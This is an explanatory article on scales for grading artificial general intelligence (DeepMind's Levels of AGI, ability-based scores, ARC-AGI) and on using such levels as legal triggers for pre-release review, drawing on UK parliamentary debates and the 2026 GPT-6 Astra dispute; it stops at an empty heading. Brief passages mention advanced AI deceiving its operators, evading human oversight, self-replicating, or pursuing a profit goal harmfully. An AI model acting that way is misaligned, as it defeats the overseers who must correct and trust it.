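# Levels of AGI and Their Use as Legal Triggers for Deployment Review

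## Why AGI came to be graded, and why lawmakers took interest

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the cognitive tasks that people can do. The word "general" distinguishes it from AI that does a single job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, in an article on military technologies, for systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists a few years later, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind that traces this history, notes that this later definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

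"Levels of AGI" reviews nine definitions of AGI and proposes replacing the single threshold with a series of levels, much as engineers grade driving automation. Its scale, now the best known of several, runs from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and most of its levels compare AI with percentiles of skilled adults. The scale was meant to provide a common language for comparing models and discussing risk. Some legislators have seen a further use for it, because it seems a statute could name a level and require the developer of any system that reaches it to get a licence or wait while the system is inspected.

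### The trouble with a yes-or-no definition

A yes-or-no definition of AGI is of little use when informed people disagree about whether a system meets it. They disagreed publicly in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

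Australian specialists disagreed with both men in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought the public evidence could not support the claim because no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge it by. She asked "Which humans? Smarter at what?" about OpenAI's description of AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans.

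Test results did not settle whether AI had reached AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored as high as 99.9% and, in one set of runs, needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels it was compared on. The foundation called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. It reserves the term for a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and its games have fixed rules and closed endings that the real world lacks.

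This dispute is mostly about what should count as AGI, rather than what Astra did. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* collects the competing criteria. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google judges by breadth, so he dates AGI to the first large language models, years before Astra. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, wants a machine that learns from far less text and with far less computing power than today's models use. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

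Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, worked through the problem on paper. The starting point was a strong claim: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones then put the claim to several families of definition:

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
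|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI |
| Place on a scale of capabilities | Not established |
| Profile on tests of human mental abilities | Not established |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not established |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence on jobs |

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the table is better read as an illustration than a measurement. But the September dispute followed the same pattern, with newer evidence and a stronger model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

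### Performance, generality and autonomy

Part of the confusion comes from packing several claims into one word. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues discuss, sets three requirements for an AGI. It must "outperform humans", which is a claim about *performance*, or how well a system does a task compared with a stated group of people. It must do so across "most economically valuable work", which is a claim about *generality*, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given performance level. It must also be "highly autonomous", which is a claim about *autonomy*, or how much the deployed system acts without human direction or approval. A system can score high on any one of these and low on the others.

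The chess engine Stockfish plays better than any human, so Morris and colleagues rate its performance as superhuman. They rate its generality as narrow because it cannot write a letter or add up a bill.

A chatbot, by contrast, will attempt many kinds of task, including letters, recipes, tax questions and code, but it does some much better than others. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as competent at short essays and simple coding but weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. Those systems were general but not very good at most tasks. Today's models are far stronger, but how many kinds of task a system can handle is still a separate question from how well it handles them.

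Now suppose that a company gives the same chatbot access to the company's email and bank account. The model itself has not changed, but when it misreads an invoice, it now makes a wrong payment instead of just writing a wrong sentence that an employee can ignore. Its autonomy has increased because someone at the company decided to give it access, while its performance and generality have stayed the same.

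Products are moving toward greater autonomy. Fried describes Astra as a model designed to work directly inside software, whereas earlier systems recommended what a person should do next. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal contract while booking a tennis court and looking for food. Morris and colleagues keep autonomy on a separate scale because, they argue, better models make more independent ways of working possible, but the people who design and deploy a system still choose among them and may sensibly choose less autonomy than the model could handle. A rule based only on performance and generality would treat a chatbot that only displays answers the same as one with access to a bank account.

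### Describing a system and drawing a legal line

A *trigger* is the condition in a law or policy that brings a duty, a review or a prohibition into force. In drink-driving law, for example, the trigger is a fixed concentration of alcohol in the blood, above which a driver commits an offence. A *deployment review* is an examination that a system must undergo before its developer releases it or a customer uses it. The reviewer might test the system, read the developer's safety evidence, or both. Depending on the law, the reviewer may have the power to delay or refuse the release.

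The United States has a similar but voluntary arrangement. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. As described in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order directs officials to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The threshold is based on cyber capabilities alone and takes no account of general intelligence. The order imposes no licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

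Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Astra went through this kind of voluntary review, and that Brockman told reporters the government had requested no changes. The European Commission has legal powers to evaluate models, Constantin adds, but only once they are on the market. So neither system required OpenAI to submit Astra for government review before release.

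DeepMind's scale of AGI levels was not ready to serve as the condition in a binding rule when its designers published it, and they were open about the gaps. They hoped that shared definitions would help regulators set clear criteria, but they offered no benchmark and called their placement of example systems approximate. They also left open which tasks make up "most cognitive tasks" and hesitated to say what share of the tasks a system must pass.

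This vagueness does little harm when the levels only describe models. Two researchers can rate a model one level apart, explain why, and carry on working. Once a level carries a penalty, the same disagreement becomes a lawsuit. The developer will ask which tasks the regulator chose, which adults it used for comparison, and why it set the threshold where it did, and a court will want answers that the regulator had settled in advance.

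Making AGI a legal trigger also changes companies' incentives. A company selling a model has good reason to announce that AGI has arrived, but if the announcement also triggered a review or a ban, the company would have good reason to find the evidence inconclusive. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft gave the term contractual force. Asked in September whether he was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He could speak freely because little now depended on the term. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also gains the power to hasten or delay regulation.

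### The question reaches the House of Lords

British parliamentarians had taken up the subject months before Astra appeared, and at first they worried about control. Lord Fairfax of Cameron tabled a question for debate on 8 January 2026 after the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned of future autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for the debate. *Superintelligent AI* (2026), in Hansard, the official report of Parliament, records that on 26 January the Government told Lord Hunt of Kings Heath that the definition of superintelligence was itself a matter of debate.

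Three days later Lord Hunt asked ministers whether they would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He cited a British precedent, as Hansard (2026) reports. The Warnock committee had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. It is a good precedent for setting a limit before the technology arrives, but the committee's task was much easier because days are simple to count and there is no agreed way to count cognitive tasks.

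Speakers disagreed about the moratorium. Lord Strasburger called the moratorium and binding international regulation the only hope, while Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but not achievable for now. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party group), thought it unenforceable and proposed a different approach. His speech, recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI Debate*, took its definitions from DeepMind's levels. He said general AI was still at level 1, "Emerging". Superintelligence was level 5, and experts disagreed about how far off it was, so he wanted a commission to study its ethics. The step from level 1 to level 2 was "much closer", and he expected the next generation of leading models to take it.

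He therefore asked the Government to open a consultation on regulating general AI at that step. He was content to leave narrow systems to the regulators of particular fields, such as the medicines regulator, which already oversees medical AI. The AI Security Institute, a state body, tests leading models by voluntary agreement. He said the consultation should also consider whether to establish the Institute in law and whether to require companies to give it access to their models.

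The proposal was more precise than most in the debate, but it rested on an old rating. DeepMind's researchers had placed general AI at level 1 in September 2023, based on ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, and did not change the rating when they revised the paper in 2025. Level 2 requires a system to match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues think it best fits what many people have always meant by AGI. Lord Tarassenko was in effect asking for a consultation on the arrival of AGI, although he did not say how anyone would establish that it had arrived. If Parliament had written level 2 into law that spring, a British official would have had to decide in September whether Astra met it, while Brockman and Huang disagreed with Walsh.

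The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, credited Lord Tarassenko with bringing "precision to the definitions" but did not promise a consultation (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She defended the existing policy of regulating most AI at the point of use, through the regulator for each sector, and would not speculate about legislation. That policy suits a system with one use but is hard to apply to a general system, which has as many points of use as users. Lord Tarassenko was pressing this difficulty, and on 3 February he tried again, asking for a working group of experts on progress towards superintelligence. Lord Leong, replying for the Government, pointed to the institute's tests for dangers such as self-replication and deception (Hansard, 2026).

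The matter remains unresolved. The King's Speech in May, which sets out the Government's planned laws, contained no separate AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). In November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British law. In December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing, arguing that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Legislators elsewhere have gone further than Lord Tarassenko, with bills that would make human-level or expert-level performance a ground for prohibition.

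Turning an AGI level into law has to be done in order. Someone must first build the scale by choosing the tasks, the people to compare systems against, and the steps between levels. Someone must then rate a real system on that scale and separately grade how much it does without human approval. A drafter can write the trigger and attach a consequence to it only after that. Finally, someone must decide who applies the trigger and whose judgment prevails when the developer disagrees.

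## The Levels of AGI matrix of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) set out the first version of the DeepMind scale in November 2023. The machine-learning conference ICML published the paper in July 2024 as a position paper, one that argues for a view, and the researchers revised it in September 2025. They drew six principles from the nine definitions of AGI they had reviewed and built the levels to fit them, without running experiments.

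### Six principles for a definition

The first principle is to define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Three older ideas conflict with this. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a human or a machine. Morris and colleagues object that the test often shows how easy people are to fool, and that modern language models already pass some versions of it. The philosopher John Searle reserved the term "strong AI" for a machine that has a mind, but scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine. Gubrud's comparison with the human brain also fails, because today's language models succeed without learning as people do. The principle suits lawmakers too, because officials can test a system's capability without deciding whether it understands anything.

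The second principle is that a definition of AGI needs both generality and performance. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the early chatbots were AGI because of their breadth. Morris's team agreed that breadth is essential but thought it has little value when the model's code or mathematics is not reliably correct.

The third principle covers cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had proposed five tests for AGI, one of which was to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. A system would need a robot body to pass that test, so "Levels of AGI" treats physical skills as optional. It does require the ability to learn, as did Murray Shanahan's definition of AGI as AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human.

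The fourth principle, that a system should be judged by its potential rather than its deployment, bears most directly on deployment review. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on results, but point out that a system may have to be deployed before anyone can observe its economic value, and that law, ethics or public opinion may prevent a capable system from being deployed at all. They would call a system AGI once it had shown in testing that it could perform the required tasks. A regulator deciding before release needs a definition of this kind, since evidence of jobs replaced arrives only afterwards.

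Fifth, the tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, a property that researchers call ecological validity. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, had suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. Morris's team liked that the task was long, complicated and realistic, but they found the test narrower than OpenAI's definition and warned that an AI whose only target was profit might pursue it in harmful ways. They count social and artistic value alongside economic value, and accept that this may mean giving up tests that are easy to score automatically.

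The last principle is to describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. This lets Morris and colleagues place rival definitions on one scale. They put the Agüera y Arcas and Norvig definition at Level 1, those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman at Level 2, and OpenAI's at Level 4. So two people who both say that AGI has arrived may be referring to levels as far apart as 1 and 4.

### The matrix

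The rows of the matrix grade performance, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Human workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
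| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson; language models on some tasks | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence (ASI), not yet achieved |

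In *Levels of AGI*, a summary of the scheme for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Morris (2024) called Level 4 "Virtuoso". The 2025 revision calls it "Exceptional", which the team thinks describes the level better, but the threshold is still the 99th percentile. A statute that had used the old name would now rely on a label the team has dropped, so drafters do better to write out the percentile.

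The comparison group also changes with the level. Level 1 compares a system with an unskilled person, Levels 2 to 4 with adults who have the relevant skill, and Level 5 with everyone. For English writing, the skilled group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Using skilled adults makes the middle levels harder to reach than the word "median" may suggest. Most adults can't program, so almost any system that can write a working program outperforms the median adult, but a system is Competent at programming only if it matches the median adult who can program. Level 1 is therefore wide, covering systems that are barely better than an unskilled person as well as those that fall just short of the typical skilled adult.

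Morris and colleagues allow that an ASI, the top level of the matrix, might do things no human can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. It would by definition outperform all humans at these tasks, but testers would have no human scores to compare it with.

### From task scores to a level

A general system's level is the minimum performance it achieves on most cognitive tasks. To apply the rule, testers would rank the system on each task against adults who have the skill, then count how many tasks meet the percentile for each level. For Levels 2 to 4 one can write the condition as:

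share of tasks on which the system reaches percentile *p* ≥ *q*

Here *p* is 50, 90 or 99, and *q* is whatever share counts as "most". The system's rating is the highest level at which it meets the condition. The system may perform far above that level on some tasks without getting a higher rating.

The chatbots of 2023 wrote essays at Level 2 but were rated Level 1 overall because they performed most other tasks at Level 1. The matrix therefore lists language models twice, as Level 2 narrow systems for essays and simple coding and as Level 1 general systems. *Levels of AGI* recommends that developers publish this mix of levels in a model's documentation, because a single level would not show it.

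*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the uneven profiles of AI models, compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. In mathematics the model scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24, which put it in roughly the top 3% of a strong group. On the puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, in about the bottom 16%. Its average over the two tests was about half a standard deviation above the human mean, so it might have been rated Competent (Level 2) under a rule based on averages. If those two tests were the whole benchmark and a system had to reach the median on both, it would stay at Level 1. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both and would reach Level 2. The paper uses these tests only to illustrate its method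 and does not assign either model a level.

In that paper, Morris and colleagues describe a system's AGI level as the "floor" of its general capabilities. This could mean a minimum across all of the system's skills or only a minimum on most tasks. The first standard is stricter because one serious weakness would limit the system's level, whereas it might make no difference under the second.

A system can also perform better in a test than it does for its users. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better pictures than most people can, despite mangled hands and unreadable lettering. They add that it may have been only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work. They want benchmarks to reflect performance as deployed, which is in tension with their fourth principle, that a demonstration of potential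 is enough. A reviewer can reach different ratings of the same product depending on which aim they follow.

### What the researchers left open

The rule needs several inputs that Morris and colleagues did not supply. They named areas a benchmark should cover, including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence and creativity, but they did not list the tasks. They also did not decide whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be required at certain levels, so it is unclear whether a system that passed 95% of a benchmark but could not learn anything new would qualify.

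"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. For a self-driving car, for example, the paper considers a comparison with a driver who has no modern safety aids uninformative, since the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. According to the paper, the answer will probably depend on the task.

"Levels of AGI" gives several answers to what share of tasks a system must perform to reach a level, so a developer and a regulator could each quote it in support of very different thresholds. It defines each level in terms of "most" tasks, and its section on testing says that a system passing "the majority" of a benchmark can be assumed to have the corresponding generality. A few lines later, the researchers predict that the required share will be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%, because people are uneven too and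 still count as generally intelligent. They mention 90% only as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set.

It is also harder to show that a system has reached a given level of AGI than to show that it hasn't. Morris and colleagues say that showing it hasn't only requires identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. Showing that it has requires testing it on a broad benchmark and adding new tasks until the remaining failures are too odd to matter. Walsh, who is confident that people would find trivial things Astra can't do, is making the first kind of argument. This caution is sensible in research, but in law it would favour a developer who wanted to stay below the trigger, because the company could easily search for failures while the regulator had to establish success across a broad range of tasks.

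The team did not offer a benchmark because building one is immensely complex and, they thought, should involve other organisations and disciplines. No one can list every task that a general system might do, so they proposed a "living benchmark", with a procedure for inventing and agreeing on new tasks. They doubted that psychologists' tests of human intelligence would measure the same thing in a machine, and they wanted open-ended and interactive tasks that may need human judges. Each of these choices would make the benchmark a better measure of general intelligence but harder to use in legislation. For instance, if testers can add tasks, a system that reaches Level 3 in March might fail to reach it in June without having changed.

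"Levels of AGI" leaves open whether an AGI benchmark should test for dangerous skills, such as deception or advanced biochemistry. It leans towards including these tests, run in isolated conditions, because most such skills also have good uses. But a public test would give malicious developers a target to train for.

DeepMind researchers have since supplied some of these missing details. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes testing AI and people on the same private tasks with the same tools. One of its illustrative profiles shows a system above the human median in all ten faculties. However, the paper would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, rather than with adults who have the skill in question,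 which is a much easier standard for programming or accountancy. It also finds existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Risks at each level

Morris and colleagues wanted each level to have its own benchmarks and list of risks. They published a sketch, and they call a fuller analysis a critical next step.

*Levels of AGI* attributes most risks below the Expert level to what people do with AI, whether by accident or on purpose. Systems at Levels 1 and 2 also make mistakes in the tasks people give them, and Competent AGI might bring rapid social change. At the Expert level, mistakes should become rarer, and the main concern is economic because AI becomes good enough to replace human workers in one industry after another. Concerns about human extinction and similar catastrophes apply mostly to Levels 4 and 5, where a system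 that can outperform its operators across many tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. The first country to reach ASI might also gain a large military advantage. All of these risks depend partly on how much independence people give the system.

Based on this sketch alone, a drafter would choose Level 3 as a trigger to protect jobs and Level 4 to prevent catastrophe. The researchers also warned that the order in which a system acquires its skills could matter, since one that mastered chemical engineering before ethical reasoning might be dangerous whatever its overall level. In their jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with a Competent floor and a few much stronger skills could replace workers in some sectors before anyone achieves Expert AGI. They leave open whether such a system might bring other risks that they had expected only at higher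 levels.

### Ratings since 2023

The general column of the matrix is out of date. Its newest system is the original Gemini, which Google announced in December 2023. The commentator Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, agreed that the models of early 2026 still fell short of Competent. He thought they were superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at coding tasks lasting several hours, but worse than almost everyone at running a project for more than a couple of days or learning from long experience. Developers have released much stronger models since, so his list is more useful as a guide to what a rating has to consider than as a description of current AI.

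DeepMind's later papers do not place any newer model at a named level. Burnell and colleagues' profiles are of hypothetical systems. The closest to an update is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Allan Dafoe, who also co-wrote the original paper. It uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI (Level 2) and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". That amounts to a judgment that no system had reached Level 2, though the paper reports no test results for it.

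Genewein and colleagues also define the levels differently. They describe AGI as matching the median human, without mentioning skill. Their ASI must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts, whereas Level 5 requires only that a system outperform every individual. They add that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. On that view, a law against "superintelligence" might apply to systems as low as Level 3.

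After OpenAI released Astra, Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to declare AGI. He did not think the latest models met even OpenAI's own definition, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*. He kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes a simpler scale of his own, on which minimal AGI handles the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Legg did not rate Astra on the Levels of AGI scale, which he helped design, so an official who needed a rating would have to produce it independently.

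## Other ways to build a scale of general intelligence

The designer of a scale must first decide what to measure. DeepMind's levels rank a system against percentiles of skilled adults. Other researchers have based scales on kinds of task, mental abilities, types of work or speed of learning, and one has set numeric cut-offs on ten measures. The choice matters in law because a system can rank high on one scale and low on another, and because officials can check some measures much more easily than others.

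### Kinds of task

DeepMind's matrix has only two columns for breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose five grades, above a zero for systems that can't do anything:

| Grade | What the system can do | Systems they rated |
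|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to similar ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None |

Systems that work in more domains get higher grades, which helps lawmakers decide who should regulate them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think a specialised system is unlikely to cause problems across several sectors, whereas a general one may spread risks from one sector to another. Their grades are therefore relevant to the disagreement between Lord Tarassenko and Baroness Lloyd, because regulating AI at the point of use works well at G.1 or G.2 but becomes harder from G.3 upwards.

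The scale doesn't measure how well a system performs. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a grade, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude as able to pursue more complex goals. The lower grades require "mastery" and the higher ones require only that the system operate successfully, but neither requirement has a pass mark. An official could confirm that a chatbot attempts legal, medical and musical tasks, but would have to decide how good its answers must be for a domain to count. To award G.4, the official would also need a list of all the domains, which the paper doesn't provide.

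### Mental abilities

Psychologists have a list of human mental abilities, built over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale on the current version, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The paper defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at each. Ten abilities count for 10% each, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

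| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

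Systems earn these points on tasks like those psychologists give people, such as recalling a story or saying which of two notes is higher. GPT-5 earned four points for transcribing speech and two for the quality of its voice, but none for rhythm or musical judgment. A developer could therefore truthfully argue that its product fell short of AGI because it scored no points for rhythm.

Each ability counts for at most 10% of the score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, and a system that outperformed every living mathematician would score the same in that subject. The scale can therefore show that a system has reached roughly the level of an educated adult, but it can't identify an expert or superhuman one. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and they say the score does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

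A regulator could check most of the individual answers without special training. The total score is harder to defend because the paper describes tasks but doesn't specify a test. Graders choose the best tests available at the time, so they may arrive at different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues see the open choice of tests as a strength, since developers can train a model on a fixed test, and they advise evaluators to reword questions to detect this. In court, though, the regulator and the developer could present different totals, each obtained by following the paper's instructions.

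#### How to add up the scores

The bigger problem is adding the scores together. A system with full marks in everything except storing memories would score 90% and still forget each day's work by the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ability scores and changes the averaging. For *n* abilities with scores *s*, the general formula is:

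average = ( (*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n* )^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest abilities pull the result down further. It becomes the geometric mean at 0 (by a separate formula, the *n*th root of the product of the scores) and the harmonic mean at −1. GPT-5 scores 58% on the ordinary average, 16% on the geometric mean and zero on the harmonic mean. (The 58% is an early figure, also given in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*; the paper now gives 57%.) Fourati prefers to average the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. If a statute set its trigger at 50%, the same test results would put GPT-5 above it on the ordinary average and far below it on Fourati's measure.

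Fourati's stricter averages are better at exposing a serious weakness, but they are sensitive to small technical choices. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so GPT-5 gets 16% only because Fourati replaces its zero for storing memories with a tiny positive number. Using 0.1% instead would give about 31%. A real improvement to 30% on that ability would raise the geometric mean to about 55%, but would add only three points to the ordinary average. A drafter who adopts such a formula also has to write the replacement number into the law.

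#### Later scores and a second list

The Center for AI Safety's website *A Definition of AGI* profiles GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old models. When Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus, one of the definition's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. But according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus then argued from ten requirements in a bet he had made, several of which looked more like superintelligence. Forrester called this moving the goalposts. Evidently, publishing a definition does not commit even its own authors to using it when a new model appears.

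DeepMind's 2026 framework also divides the mind into ten parts, but Enterprise DNA lists different ones: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. The framework has no separate category for speed, which is worth a tenth of the Hendrycks score, but it has one for social cognition, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across knowledge, vision and reasoning. Because Burnell and colleagues compare each faculty with the range of human performance, their profiles can also show where a system is far above most people. Alongside the framework, DeepMind announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

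### Kinds of work

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a simpler scale with five stages of AI: chatbots, which hold conversations; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help invent things; and organisations, which can do the work of an organisation.

A system moves up this ladder by doing a different kind of work, even if it does it badly, so an agent that books the wrong flight still counts as an agent. A company could turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to a web browser, without improving the model. A regulator could verify the third stage from a product's documentation, and GPT-6 Astra would fit it. The fifth stage is much harder to verify because organisations range from a corner shop to a hospital. Chojecki (2025) makes this complaint about such ladders generally in *An Operational Kardashev-Style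 Scale for Autonomous AI*, calling them "descriptive, not operational".

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which is closer to what worries many legislators. But Aguilera Briones points out that the definition does not specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, or how much supervision and cost are acceptable. OpenAI also did not provide the evidence its own definition requires when it released Astra. According to EconoTimes (2026), it highlighted Astra's score on a set of games and reported no result on GDPval, its test of tasks from real occupations.

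A definition of AGI can use profit, which is easier to measure than work. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, a figure an accountant could audit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone also earned billions without being intelligent. Evidence of profits, like evidence of jobs replaced, comes too late for a review before release.

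### Speed of learning

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns tasks it was not prepared for. He does not think skill measures intelligence, since a system can acquire skill through enormous amounts of practice. The first two versions of ARC-AGI use visual puzzles that most people find easy, and the third uses the unfamiliar games described earlier. A system scores higher by solving more of these problems. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots the cost of each task beside the score because the foundation considers efficiency part of intelligence.

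Scores have risen quickly. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner solved 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. A legislature that had set a threshold of 50% in the spring might have thought it was years away, but Astra scored 62.7% in September.

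These results are the easiest for a regulator to verify, because the puzzles are private and a computer can count the correct answers, the moves and the cost. But scores still depend on the test set-up. Astra scored 62.7% when ARC Prize tested it with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry its own notes forward. OpenAI supplied the harness used for the much-quoted 99.9%, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%, again with a special set-up, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) notes that users were still reporting faults.

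ARC-AGI leaves out most of what people do at work. A program built for the competition may solve 91% of the puzzles and still be unable to draft a contract. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called success on the test impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. A low score can also mislead, because a system could know enough medicine to replace a doctor and still be slow to learn an unfamiliar game. A law based on ARC-AGI would not cover that system.

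### Numeric gates

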